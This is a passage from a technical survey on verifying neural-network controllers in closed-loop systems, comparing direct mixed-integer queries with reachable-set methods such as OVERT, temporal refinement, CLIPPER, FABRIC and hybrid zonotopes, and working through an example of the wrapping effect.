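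ReLU networks made it possible to use mixed-integer solvers instead. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) encoded a pendulum and its controller as one mixed-integer program and proved that the program has a solution exactly when some initial state leads to the target set in n steps. This equivalence requires piecewise-linear dynamics, so they trained small networks to approximate the pendulum's sine and cosine terms. Their UNSAT answers therefore apply to the approximation and not strictly to the pendulum.

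Their tool, NSVerify, still found an asymmetry in the controller that simulation could easily miss. One query checked whether the pendulum, leaning left and already turning left, could reach a leftward speed of 0.2 one step later. The answer was SAT, with a trajectory in which the controller pushed slightly further left. The mirror-image query on the right was UNSAT. Each query took about 50 milliseconds. The asymmetry may come from the controller's training data.

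For longer horizons, Akintunde and colleagues started the pendulum up to π/64 radians off vertical and checked whether it could still be beyond a given angle after n steps. In one SAT answer, the controller applied torques of −1.54 and then −0.93. Both torques were in the right direction, but the controller hadn't had enough time, so a SAT answer may mean that the requirement is unreasonable rather than that the controller is bad. The program grew in proportion to n, with about 246 binary variables per step. Solution time grew much faster, from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight, depending on the angle.

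In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) verified VerticalCAS, a system of nine networks that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, the pilot's aircraft is descending, and the two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds. The environment is less predictable because the pilot may choose among three accelerations after each advisory, so six seconds allow 3⁶ = 729 sequences of choices.

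A single program can represent these choices with binary variables. Akintunde and colleagues compared this encoding with a smaller program for each sequence. The smaller programs are independent, so eight processes can solve them in parallel and stop once one has a solution. For the fastest initial descent, 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft are still too close at five seconds. The parallel search found this violation in 3.8 seconds, while the single program took 751 seconds. Trying the smaller programs one at a time took only 2.2 seconds because the first one had a solution.

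Proofs were much slower because the search has to rule out every sequence. At six seconds the aircraft are far enough apart again, and the parallel search took nine and a half minutes to prove it. The same search without parallel processes took 31 minutes, and the single program hadn't finished after two hours. The proof also covers only three accelerations, although a real pilot may choose any value in a range. The experiment is better evidence that the method can find faults within a few steps than that it can prove there are none.

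### How OVERT bounds nonlinear dynamics

Unlike the last two studies, OVERT gives a sound proof for a system with curved dynamics, because its piecewise-linear bounds contain the true function throughout the range in question.

OVERT begins by rewriting the equations of motion so that each nonlinear function has only one input. The pendulum needs one new variable, v = sin θ. For a more complicated expression such as sin(x² + y − log z), OVERT introduces one variable for x², one for log z, one for each sum or difference and one for the sine. The sums and differences are already linear, so only the square, the logarithm and the sine need bounds.

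Products take more work. The car's motion contains its speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading, and a product of two variables is not linear. OVERT uses the identity

p · q = exp(log p + log q),

which turns the product into three functions of one variable and an addition. The identity holds only for positive numbers, while the cosine of the car's initial heading is negative. OVERT therefore shifts and rescales each factor so that it runs from a small positive number ξ to 1 + ξ. If p lies between a and b, the new variable is (p − a)/(b − a) + ξ. The original product equals a constant times the product of the new variables, plus linear terms, so only the new product needs the logarithms.

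The drawback is some slack in each of the three bounds. Later tools avoid the chain of auxiliary functions, as Akinwande and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper on CLIPPER. These tools enclose a function of several variables directly by placing a grid over the inputs, computing a lower and an upper value at each grid point, and interpolating between neighbouring points.

To bound a function of one variable, OVERT separates the parts that curve upward from those that curve downward. The sine, for example, curves downward between 0 and π/2. Chords on this part lie below the curve and tangents lie above it, so chords form the lower bound and tangents the upper one. Between −π/2 and 0 the sine curves upward, so tangents form the lower bound and chords the upper one.

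The tool places the breaks between segments so as to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For chords, each interior break xᵢ must satisfy

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

At the break, the curve is parallel to the chord that would join the break's two neighbours, and is also at its furthest from that chord. For two chords on the sine between 0 and π/2, the condition becomes cos x₁ = 1/(π/2) ≈ 0.637, so the break is at 0.881 radians. The two chords are never more than 0.06 below the sine, whereas a single chord would lie up to 0.21 below it.

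A single tangent is tightest when it touches the curve at the middle of its interval. The area under a straight line is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, and no tangent can be lower there than the curve. However, OVERT makes the outermost tangents on each curved part touch the curve at that part's endpoints, so that the bound meets the bound on the next part. With two tangents between 0 and π/2, the upper bound is v = θ up to 1 radian and v = 1 after that, and it exceeds the sine by at most 0.16.

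Sidrane and colleagues then move the upper bound up and the lower bound down by a small margin, 0.01 in this example, to protect against rounding errors. A badly placed break makes a bound looser but still sound, because any chord or tangent is valid on its own side. OVERT gives the solver each bound as a weighted sum of tent-shaped functions, each peaking at one break. The tents consist of maxima and minima, which the solver encodes with binary variables much as it encodes ReLUs.

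Two segments are enough to show the principle, but the experiments used as many as needed to keep the relative error below 2 percent. The extra segments add binary variables, but the solver's running time depended much more on the binary variables from the network.

### The boxes inside the feasibility algorithm

The bounds on the sine are valid only over a known range of angles. At step 0 the initial set supplies that range, but at step 10 the tool first has to find out which angles are possible. OVERT's feasibility algorithm therefore computes boxes as it goes:

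1. Bound the nonlinear terms over the current box, which at the start is the initial set.
2. Add these bounds to those from all earlier steps.
3. Solve the feasibility program from the initial set to the end of the current step. If the answer is SAT, stop with a candidate violation.
4. Compute a box for the next step from the current box alone, and return to 1.

The last part is ordinary set computation at a symbolic depth of 1. Boxes computed this way suffer from the wrapping effect, so the query doesn't avoid it entirely. If a box is too wide, the tool has to cover angles that the pendulum never reaches, using looser bounds or more segments.

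Loose boxes do limited harm because the query uses them only as ranges for the bounds and doesn't restart from them. In the pendulum benchmark, one-step boxes alone were too loose to prove that θ stays above −0.2167, but the query built on such boxes proved it for all 25 steps. Part of the reason is that when the range is wider, OVERT can add segments to its bounds on the sine until the error is back below 2 percent. If the next step starts from a box, however, the box's unreachable corners stay in the computation for good.

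OVERT handled longer horizons than the earlier encodings. It resolved the pendulum query over 25 steps, while the general nonlinear solver dReal timed out on the pendulum. It also resolved queries over 15 steps for the cart with the rotating weight, including one with a controller that had three hidden layers of 100 units, and over 55 steps for an adaptive cruise control. For the car, OVERT found real violations with all three controllers, which was easy because every trajectory from the initial set misses the goal.

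### What a direct query preserves

The cruise control shows most clearly why the form of the unsafe set matters. The car must stay behind the one in front by at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times its own speed. If a tool stores separate ranges for the two positions and the speed, the natural check combines the smallest position of the car in front with the largest position and speed of the car behind. These extremes may never occur together, so the check can fail even if the cars are always far enough apart. A direct query contains the inequality itself, so it doesn't have to combine the extremes of separate ranges.

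Reachable-set methods can also bound the whole expression by treating it as one more variable. Sidrane and colleagues did this, and their sets proved the property too. But the user must then know the property before computing the sets, which reduces the advantage of computing them once and checking several properties later.

A query also keeps the relationships between variables at different steps. With the invented but plausible controller bounds from the previous section, the angle at step 1 lay between 1 and 1.22 and the velocity between −0.814 and −0.47. If the next step starts from that box, θ(2) ranges from 0.919 to 1.173. If θ(2) is instead written in terms of the starting angle and velocity, it ranges only from 0.933 to 1.159. The box makes the range about an eighth wider in one step, and the excess carries over into the next.

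Zonotopes also preserve linear connections of this kind, but they lose connections that depend on which hidden units are on or off. For example, a hidden unit may be on at step 3 only for starting states that also switch another unit off at step 7. The binary variables in an unrolled program record such combinations, and the solver can rule out the ones that no trajectory produces.

The last argument is that a yes-or-no question takes less work to answer. Suppose the smallest angle the pendulum can reach at some step is −0.1, and the solver's quick lower bound for one group of cases is −0.18. Because that bound is above −0.2167, a query can discard the whole group. A search for the exact minimum has to keep splitting the group, which could still contain a value below −0.1. The set computation must also finish two such searches for every state variable, including those that don't appear in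 the property. Sidrane and colleagues recommend the query whenever nobody needs the set itself.

In the researchers' experiments, though, the queries' extra precision never changed a verdict. The queries proved as many properties as the reachable sets did, once OVERT computed some of those sets over several steps. The researchers expect that some properties can be proved only by the query, and their reasoning is sound, but their benchmarks didn't include such a property.

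### Tighter bounds for a growing program

Opponents of direct queries point out that the program grows with every step and every undecided unit, and that the time to solve it can grow far faster, as it did for NSVerify. Much of the research on these encodings has tried to reduce the computation each binary variable adds.

The bounds l and u on a unit's input in the ReLU inequalities strongly affect how well the solver can discard cases. Any valid pair gives an exact encoding, but loose bounds weaken the linear relaxation that the solver uses for this. At an input of 0, widening the bounds from ±1 to ±10 raises the largest output that the relaxation allows from 0.5 to 5. With tight bounds, more units are also known to be always on or always off, which removes their binary variables.

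Sosnin and Tsay (2024) measured how much this helps over several steps in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. They trained 100 controllers with six layers of ten units for a linear system with four state variables, and unrolled each loop for four steps. The task was to find the furthest state in a random direction. This is an optimisation problem rather than a feasibility query, but it has the same constraints.

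Sosnin and Tsay computed l and u in several ways. The method that needs the least computation passes intervals from layer to layer, and CROWN passes linear bounds. Another method needs more computation because it solves two optimisation problems for every unit, one for the smallest input and one for the largest. These problems can be relaxed to linear programs or solved exactly as mixed-integer programs. They also tried a finer encoding that divides each unit's weighted sum into up to four parts, which tightens the relaxation but adds variables.

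| Method for l and u | Time for the bounds (s) | Relaxation gap (%) | Time to solve the program (s) | Solved within an hour, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.03 | 2,217,424 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.35 | 463,992 | 933 | 73 |
| Linear programs | 9.4 | 5,016 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, sums in four parts | 85 | 3,134 | 272 | 96 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 1,126 | 40 | 5.7 | 100 |

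The relaxation gap is the distance between the relaxed program's optimum and the true optimum. The solution times are averages over the problems that every method solved, so they understate the advantage of the tighter bounds. But exact bounds aren't worth computing for a single question, because they take almost 19 minutes, while linear programs with the finer encoding take about six minutes in total. Exact bounds become worthwhile when the user wants to solve many programs for the same loop, since the bounds can be reused.

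Sosnin and Tsay point out that the exact bounds form the tightest box around the reachable states at each step, and that this box may be enough to prove safety. In that case, preparing for the query has become a set computation. Their results also suggest that depth is a greater obstacle than the number of units. When a single layer of 60 units replaced six layers of ten, every method solved all 100 problems, and the average solution time was about a minute even with simple intervals.

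Later work combines quickly computed bounds with an exact program. Hosseini and colleagues propagate bounds through all the time steps and use them to fix some of the binary variables before the mixed-integer solver starts. Their method was faster than the previous best on every instance with a limited horizon, by up to a factor of ten. Another option is to simplify the network. When Sidrane and colleagues retrained a small controller with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, their set computations ran significantly faster, though they did not settle how the penalty affects control quality.

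Akinwande and colleagues still consider mixed-integer encodings unable to handle large networks, and CLIPPER replaces them with linear bounds on the unrolled loop and its own branch and bound. The difficulty is making a split improve the bounds. Suppose CLIPPER has fixed a unit as on, so that its input a is at least 0, and must compute a lower bound on θ(n). For any β ≥ 0, θ(n) − βa is at most θ(n), so a lower bound on θ(n) − βa is also a lower bound on θ(n). CLIPPER can then adjust β and the slopes of the ReLU bounds by gradient steps to raise this lower bound as far as it can.

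## The case for combining the two

CLIPPER's branch and bound can answer a yes-or-no question about the unrolled loop, but most of the tests in the CLIPPER paper use it to compute reachable sets. Other tools also combine the two methods. The argument for combining them is that step-by-step sets and fully unrolled queries are two ends of one scale.

Symbolic depth is the number of time steps encoded together as one system of constraints, and the two methods sit at opposite ends of this scale. Between them, the designer can divide the horizon into blocks, encode each block as one system, and concretise, or store an explicit set, only between blocks. On this view, choosing between sets and queries is largely a matter of choosing how often to concretise and at which steps. Sidrane and colleagues describe the two as often complementary, because queries lose less precision while sets keep long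 horizons tractable.

The best depth depends on the system, and the controller can keep it low. Akinwande and colleagues, in their paper on CLIPPER, consider an emergency braking system with an image-based controller that Cai, Fan and Bak studied in 2025. Cai and colleagues divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They unrolled a few control steps at a time, bounded the result and mapped it back to the cells. Unrolling more steps at a time let them prove more cells safe, but the convolutional networks in the loop limited them to three. They could neither prove nor refute safety for 3,868 cells.

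### One-step boxes, then a longer optimisation

In OVERT, the user supplies a list of block lengths. For the pendulum, Sidrane and colleagues used blocks of 10, 10 and 5 steps. The first block runs as follows:

1. Bound the sine over the initial set and compute a box for step 1. Repeat from each new box until there is a box for every step up to 9, and keep all the bounds on the sine.
2. Bound the sine over the box at step 9.
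3. Encode all ten steps as one mixed-integer program that starts from the initial set. Minimise and then maximise each state variable at step 10.
4. Store the resulting box, discard the constraints and start the next block from the box.

A box for n state variables takes 2n optimisations, or four for the pendulum and twelve for the cruise control. Over the pendulum's 25 steps, OVERT computes 22 one-step boxes and three multi-step ones, so it solves 100 optimisation problems. The largest has at most 500 binary variables for the network, compared with 1,250 in the fully unrolled program.

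The one-step boxes supply the ranges for the bounds on the sine, as in OVERT's feasibility algorithm. Here they are also the reachable sets for the steps inside a block, so none of them may contain an unsafe angle.

OVERT also guards against numerical error in the optimisations. While a solver minimises θ, it tracks the smallest value it has found and a proven lower bound on θ. OVERT builds the box from the proven bounds, so the box may be slightly too large but never too small.

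For the larger pendulum controller, with two layers of 50 units, this hybrid-symbolic method proved the property in just under 12 minutes. One-step boxes took less than 4 minutes but were too loose to prove it. The sets improved less on the other benchmarks, so extra depth doesn't always justify the extra computation. For the car and the cart with the rotating weight, Sidrane and colleagues had to use blocks of five steps to keep the programs manageable. For the cruise control, blocks of 20, 20 and 15 steps tightened the sets only modestly, which they attribute to the closed loop itself.

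The same idea can shorten a yes-or-no query. The hybrid version of OVERT's feasibility algorithm sometimes computes a multi-step box, treats it as a new initial set and poses the remaining queries from there. With these resets at steps 10 and 20, no query covers more than ten steps. Sidrane and colleagues described this version but did not need it, because the ordinary queries ran fast enough in their tests. They expected resets to make the queries faster still but left testing this to later work.

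A reset makes counterexamples less useful. An UNSAT answer is still a proof, because the box contains every reachable state. But a SAT answer describes a trajectory that starts somewhere in the box at step 10, perhaps in a corner that the pendulum never reaches. Simulating the true equations from that state cannot show whether the violation is real. The tool would also need another query to find a state in the initial set that leads to it.

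### Choosing the steps automatically

Sidrane and colleagues chose the block lengths by hand, using data from earlier runs. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) automates the choice with a method called temporal refinement. The user specifies a time budget, and the algorithm uses it in two phases.

In the search phase, the algorithm computes the set at step 1 from the initial set, then the set at step 2 from the initial set with two steps encoded together, then the set at step 3 with three, and so on. Before each new query, it estimates whether it can afford to continue. Let n be the horizon, k the depth reached so far and τ the longest time per step that any query has taken. A query of depth k + 1 should then take (k + 1)τ, and the remaining n − k − 1 steps should take (n − k − 1)τ. The sum is

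(k + 1)τ + (n − k − 1)τ = nτ,

so the search continues as long as nτ is less than the remaining budget. The estimate assumes that ten steps take equally long in one query or in ten, although the time for a query can grow exponentially with depth. The algorithm partly corrects for this by updating τ after every query. As τ rises and the remaining budget shrinks, the search eventually stops.

In the jump phase, the algorithm covers the rest of the horizon in blocks no longer than the depth it has reached. Suppose the horizon is 25 steps and the search stops at depth 7. The other 18 steps need at least three blocks, so the algorithm uses three blocks of six steps. Blocks of 7, 7 and 4 would also cover them, but the short last block could leave a loose final set. If a query takes too long, the algorithm stops the solver early, uses the bounds proven so far and shortens the later blocks.

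Each query in the search for a workable depth also produces a tight set for one of the early steps. Small errors at the start compound over the horizon, so tight early sets make all the later ones tighter. With an unlimited budget, the algorithm stays in the search phase and computes every set directly from the initial set, while with a very small budget it computes one-step boxes. The sets are sound in either case, because the budget affects only how tight they are.

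Sidrane and Tumova tested the algorithm on four of the OVERT problems and reported similar error in 20 to 70 percent less time than with hand-chosen blocks. The saving was 21 percent for the pendulum and 24 percent for the cart with the rotating weight. The largest savings were for the car:

| Car controller | Result | One-step boxes | Blocks chosen by hand | Blocks chosen automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
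| 100 units | volume ratio | 37.7 | 4.90 | 3.89 |
| 100 units | time (s) | 10.3 | 400 | 117 |
| 200 units | volume ratio | 37.9 | 5.29 | 4.43 |
| 200 units | time (s) | 11.1 | 378 | 131 |

The volume ratio is the total volume of the computed boxes divided by the total volume of boxes drawn around a million simulated trajectories, so a perfect result would be close to 1. Because the car has four state variables, the differences look larger in volume than in width. For the controller with 100 units, the corresponding width ratios are 1.88, 1.31 and 1.28.

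These savings are probably larger than a new user would get. Sidrane and Tumova ran each problem with several budgets and then selected a run that matched or beat the hand-chosen blocks. Someone who doesn't know a good budget in advance may do worse, because a larger budget doesn't guarantee tighter sets and the algorithm can overrun its budget. The user must still tune the rule for stopping the solver early. But the hand-chosen blocks also benefited from earlier runs, and when Sidrane and Tumova allowed the pendulum computation more time than the hand-chosen version took, the error fell by 40 percent.

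### CLIPPER

OVERT and temporal refinement both give each block to a mixed-integer solver. CLIPPER, from September 2026, uses linear bounds and its own branch and bound instead, and it can decide where more precision is needed while it runs. Its core procedure has three steps:

1. Build one graph for the whole horizon. The inputs are the starting state and any disturbances. Each time step contains a copy of the controller, a node for each nonlinear term in the dynamics, and a linear layer that adds these up to give the next state.
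2. Place a linear relaxation at every nonlinear node.
3. Run branch and bound on the graph. For each subproblem, substitute the linear bounds through the graph to bound the quantity in the property, such as θ at step 25. Return a counterexample if a subproblem contains one, and VERIFIED once no subproblem is left.

For the network, the relaxations in step 2 are the usual lines above and below each unit. For the dynamics, CLIPPER starts from piecewise-linear bounds over a grid of points and covers them with a single line on each side, or a plane if the term depends on several variables. Any slope a gives a sound lower line if the line starts low enough. With L(p) for the piecewise-linear lower bound at grid point p, the highest safe intercept is

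b = the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over all grid points p.

Suppose the sine is bounded between 0 and 1.2 radians, with grid points at 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and L equals the sine at those points. A lower line with slope 0.777 passes through both ends of the curve and lies up to 0.10 below it. If CLIPPER splits the range at 0.6, each half gets its own line, and the largest gap falls to about 0.035. CLIPPER can also adjust these slopes by gradient steps, as it does for the ReLU bounds.

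#### Splitting in the middle of the horizon

CLIPPER can split on an undecided unit of the network or on a state variable at any time step. Suppose it splits the pendulum's angle at step 8. One subproblem covers the trajectories with θ(8) ≤ 0.6, and the other those with θ(8) ≥ 0.6. In both, the sine and the controller at step 8 take a smaller range of angles, which tightens the bounds from that step on. Such a split at step 0 divides the initial set, but a split at a later step has no counterpart when verifying a network by itself.

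Splits of the dynamics have to follow the grid lines. If a cut falls between two lines, CLIPPER extends the piece outward to the nearest line, so the two pieces may overlap. The result is still sound because every trajectory of the original subproblem belongs to at least one piece.

CLIPPER uses the gradient to score how strongly the bound on the property depends on each node, then splits the node with the highest score. It scores units and state variables the same way, so it can compare the two kinds of split directly. The score only roughly estimates how much a split will improve the bound, and Akinwande and colleagues leave better scoring rules to future work.

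#### From a verdict to a set

The core procedure returns a proof or a counterexample, as a feasibility query does. It can also produce a set, because a bound is a property it can prove. For example, proving that θ never falls below −0.1 gives a lower bound of −0.1 on θ. CLIPPER computes a lower and an upper bound for each state variable, and these bounds form a box.

By default, CLIPPER does this one step at a time, starting each step from the previous box. If a box fails the safety check, CLIPPER bounds that step again from the initial set, with all the earlier steps encoded together. The one-step boxes provide the ranges for the relaxations, as they do in OVERT. If the bound is still too loose, CLIPPER can split a state at an earlier step. Each part then needs its own sequence of one-step boxes from that point on, because a relaxation computed for one part isn't valid for trajectories that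 pass through the other. The property holds if every part passes the check.

With OVERT, the user chooses where to do deeper computation before the run starts. CLIPPER first concretises at every step, then does deeper computation only where the resulting boxes are not enough for a proof.

#### Two ablations

Akinwande and colleagues measured how much the splits inside the horizon help by comparing CLIPPER with a version that could split only the initial set. Both versions created 96 subproblems. The restricted version's final set had 1.4 times the volume of CLIPPER's on the unicycle benchmark and 1.7 times on the attitude-control benchmark.

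The benefit is moderate. With four and six state variables, these factors correspond to boxes about 8 or 9 percent wider in each variable. The restricted version was also faster, taking 86 seconds on the unicycle compared with CLIPPER's 108, and 2,272 seconds on attitude control compared with CLIPPER's 2,619. It could have used the extra time to split the initial set further. The comparison therefore shows that a split inside the horizon helps more than a split of the initial set, but not how the two versions compare when given equal time.

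The other test compared two ways to relax the products in the unicycle's equations of motion. CLIPPER encloses them directly. When Akinwande and colleagues instead broke them into simpler functions, as OVERT does, the set at step 15 was about 3.3 times smaller in volume, but the computation took 88 seconds instead of 12. A tool that can split might use the time saved by the direct enclosure to recover the lost precision, but the test didn't measure this because neither version was allowed to split.

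Neither test provides much evidence about splitting units. Across the whole competition suite, CLIPPER's scoring rule always selected a state to split, never a unit. The unicycle's controller has 500 units, but only seven were undecided in the first pass over the horizon. Most of the looseness came from the dynamics. The benchmarks therefore support splitting states at intermediate steps, but the benefit of mixing both kinds of split would have to be demonstrated on systems with larger networks.

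### Forward from the start and backward from the target

Tools can also combine the methods by working from both ends of the horizon. FABRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues published earlier in 2026, divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. It computes forward sets from the initial set and backward sets from the unsafe set or the goal, and compares them at step F.

For an avoid property, no forward set up to step F may overlap the unsafe set, and the forward set at step F must not contain any state from which the system might become unsafe within the next B steps. For a reach property, the forward set at step F must lie inside a set of states from which the system is certain to reach the goal. With disturbances, "might" means that at least one possible disturbance leads to the unsafe set, and "certain" means that every possible disturbance leads to the goal.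 As in other backward analyses, the avoid property needs an overestimate of the backward set, and the reach property needs an underestimate.

The program for the overestimate is close to a feasibility query. Its constraints require the current state to lie in the system's operating region and the next state to lie in the unsafe set, with the dynamics and the network linking the two states. FABRIC minimises and maximises each variable of the current state under these constraints. Without an objective, the same program would check whether any state in the operating region leads to an unsafe state in one step.

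The first box is usually loose because the bounds on the dynamics have to cover the whole operating region. FABRIC therefore uses the box as a smaller operating region and solves the programs again. It stops when the volume shrinks by less than 1 percent or after ten rounds. Compared with the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP, this took less time and produced backward sets with over 40 times less volume for the unicycle and over 2,900 times less for attitude control. Part of the difference arose because HyBReach-MILP often reached its time limit and returned unfinished bounds. Attitude control has six dimensions, so a factor of 2,900 in volume corresponds to a box only about four times narrower in each variable.

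Underestimates are harder to compute. In the most successful of three variants, FABRIC takes sample points from the overestimate, keeps those it can show lead to the goal, and fits a large box inside their convex hull. It then computes a forward reachable set from the box and accepts the box only if that set lies within the goal. So the backward half of FABRIC also depends on forward sets. For attitude control, five backward steps of this kind took about an hour and a half.

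Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone on three systems, each with three sizes of controller. The times for the medium controllers, in seconds, were:

| System | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reach property | FABRIC, avoid property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Attitude control | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

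One forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a run for each. With both runs counted, FABRIC was 2.2 times as fast as forward analysis on the unicycle with this controller and 3.7 times as fast with the largest one. On attitude control, it took almost twice as long as forward analysis, although it was faster when checking only the avoid property. On the easy cart problem, the backward computation took longer than the whole forward analysis.

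The unicycle result came from replacing only the last 3 of 50 forward steps with backward ones. Akinwande and colleagues kept the backward part to at most a quarter of the horizon in every test, because a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one. They chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand, so FABRIC has the same difficulty that temporal refinement addresses for forward sets. They leave automatic selection to future work.

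### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes let a tool compute reachable sets and still leave the difficult part to a solver. A hybrid zonotope has ordinary weights, weights that must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect the weights. The two-valued weights are equivalent to 0-or-1 variables. Each combination of their values selects one convex piece, so nine such weights can describe up to 512 pieces.

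Each undecided unit adds one two-valued weight, four ordinary weights and three equations to the exact sets in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*.

The method first builds a set of pairs, each containing a starting state and the state the system reaches from it at step t. For the pairs that start in the initial set, the end states form the forward reachable set. For the pairs that end in the unsafe set, the starting states form the backward reachable set. The pairs record where each reached state came from, which a box at step t does not.

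The tool checks safety by testing whether the reachable set intersects the unsafe set. It combines the equations for both sets, requires them to describe the same point, and uses a solver to check whether any weights satisfy all the constraints. This is a mixed-integer feasibility problem, and the tool solves one for each step after the start. When the sets are exact, the problem has a solution if and only if some trajectory is unsafe at that step.

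The paper presents not having to unroll the network as an advantage of the method. Building the sets does take little more than arranging matrices, although the tool also needs bounds on each unit's input, which it gets from CROWN. But the exact set has a two-valued weight for every undecided unit, just as an unrolled query has a binary variable for each one. The representation therefore mostly postpones the search until the intersection test, and the worst-case hardness results for queries apply to that test as well.

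If the user limits the number of two-valued weights, the tool scores each undecided unit by the area of the triangle in its linear relaxation, which is −l·u/2 for an input between l and u. A unit with an input between −1 and 1 scores 0.5, and one with an input between −0.1 and 2 scores 0.1. The tool represents the highest-scoring units exactly and relaxes the others. Raising the limit never makes the resulting set larger, but raising the time budget in temporal refinement has no such guarantee.

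The main test was a small system of two carts connected by springs and dampers, with a recurrent network of four units replacing the equations of motion and another of eight units as the controller. There were 3, 5, 6 and 9 undecided units at steps 2 to 5, so a limit of nine gave exact sets, while a limit of two gave visibly larger ones. The backward set for a small unsafe region contained every starting state that leads into it at step 5, whereas a SAT answer would have supplied only one. The test had at most nine undecided units at any step, so it cannot show how the method would perform on controllers with hundreds. Because a trained network replaced the equations of motion, even the exact sets describe that network's predictions, which may differ from how the carts actually move.

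## How much tightness is lost when sets are made explicit

A hybrid zonotope can store a reachable set exactly while few units are undecided. Most tools store a simpler set, usually a box, which contains states that the system never reaches. These extra states can make a proof fail, and so can the looser approximations that a tool substitutes for the true functions. A direct query avoids only some of these losses of tightness. A system with two state variables and one ReLU is small enough to show all of them by hand.

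### A worked example

The state consists of two numbers, a and b, with the update

a(t+1) = a(t) − b(t)

b(t+1) = ReLU(a(t)).

At the start, a lies anywhere between −1 and 1, and b is 0. One step later a has not changed and b equals ReLU(a(0)). At step 2,

a(2) = a(0) − ReLU(a(0)).

If a(0) is positive, the two terms cancel and a(2) is 0. If a(0) is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and a(2) equals a(0). The true range of a(2) is therefore [−1, 0].

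A tool that works with one-step boxes gets a much wider range. Its box at step 1 is the smallest one that contains the reachable set, with a in [−1, 1] and b in [0, 1]. Over that box, a − b ranges from −1 − 1 = −2 to 1 − 0 = 1, so the next box has a in [−2, 1]. The upper end comes from the corner with a = 1 and b = 0, which no trajectory passes through because b is 1 whenever a is 1.

Suppose a state is unsafe if a is at least 0.5 at step 2. The box overlaps the unsafe set, so the result is inconclusive. With a direct query, the solver instead searches for a starting value that satisfies a(0) − ReLU(a(0)) ≥ 0.5. The left side is 0 when the unit is on and a(0) when it is off, in which case a(0) is at most 0. Neither case reaches 0.5, so the query is UNSAT and the system is safe.

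The error also grows with time. From step 3 on, b is always 0 and a stays fixed at some value between −1 and 0. The boxes keep subtracting values of b that no longer occur, and at step t they allow any a from −t to 1. By step 25, the box spans 26 units in a, while the true range spans 1.

The query didn't need an exact ReLU to succeed. A linear relaxation of the unrolled system can replace the ReLU's lower side with a single line, ReLU(a) ≥ αa, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Then

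a(2) ≤ a(0) − αa(0) = (1 − α)a(0) ≤ 1 − α.

With α = 1 the line is ReLU(a) ≥ a, and the bound becomes a(2) ≤ 0, which proves safety. With α = 0 the line is ReLU(a) ≥ 0, and the bound is a(2) ≤ 1, no better than the box. Both lines are sound, but only slopes above 0.5 give a proof. A tool that tunes the slope by gradient steps will find one, because the bound falls steadily as α rises. But it needs a different slope for the lower bound on b at step 1, where the best slope is 0 and a slope of 1 only gives b ≥ −1. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, and here it recovers the exact range [−1, 0].

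### Intermediate shapes and the wrapping effect

The one-step boxes failed because the box at step 1 dropped the connection between a and b, and the next step started from that box. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) notes that such losses can make the computed set grow exponentially even though the exact set stays small.

Moore's classical illustration of this loss is a square that rotates without changing size. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) calculates that replacing the square with an upright box after a turn of θ multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is about 1.41 for a turn of 45 degrees. After eight such turns, the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Smaller steps make the growth worse, and after 36 turns of 10 degrees the box is about 200 times as wide.

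This growth can occur even when the system contracts. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies recurrent networks that read long texts, but its analysis of linear updates also applies to control loops. In one example, each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15 percent and adds a small input. No reachable state is further from the origin than 4.7 times the largest input, but the half-width of the box grows by roughly a fifth per step, reaching about 236 times the largest input at step 25.

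One-step boxes lose no tightness under some linear updates. If an update multiplies the state by a matrix T, the widths of the next box depend on |T|, which is T with every minus sign removed. Over three steps, repeated boxing multiplies the widths by |T| · |T| · |T|, while the widths of the smallest box around the true set depend on |T · T · T|. The two are equal if T is diagonal or has no negative entries, because then nothing cancels. In the worked example, the boxes missed the cancellation between a(0) and ReLU(a(0)).

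Feedback control tends to violate this condition, because a controller that pushes a system back toward a target introduces minus signs. With the invented but plausible controller bounds used earlier for the pendulum, the linear part of one step is

θ(1) = θ(0) + 0.1ω(0)

ω(1) = −0.71θ(0) + 0.6ω(0).

If these coefficients stayed the same and the bounds had no slack, the true set would shrink by about 18 percent per step in the long run. Without the minus sign, the same coefficients make the boxes grow by about 13 percent per step. The boxes can therefore grow without limit even when the controller makes the true set shrink.

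Other shapes avoid some of this loss. A disk stays a disk when it rotates. Xie and Alanwar prove that, for a fixed rotation with one real input per step, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times that of the reachable set, however long the system runs. Zonotopes can also rotate without loss. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA did better than CLIPPER on the unicycle and navigation benchmarks, where the set of positions rotates as the heading turns.

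A zonotope is still not exact in the worked example. It bounds ReLU(a) between two parallel lines, 0.5a and 0.5a + 0.5, so a(2) lies between −1 and 0.5. The zonotope just touches the unsafe set, so the result is still inconclusive.

Splitting the initial set at a = 0 removes the relaxation error, because the unit is then always on or always off in each half. But the box for the positive half is [0, 1] × [0, 1], which omits the fact that b equals a there, so a(2) can still appear to be as high as 1. The tool would have to cut the positive half into at least three equal pieces to prove the property with boxes.

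### The final shape

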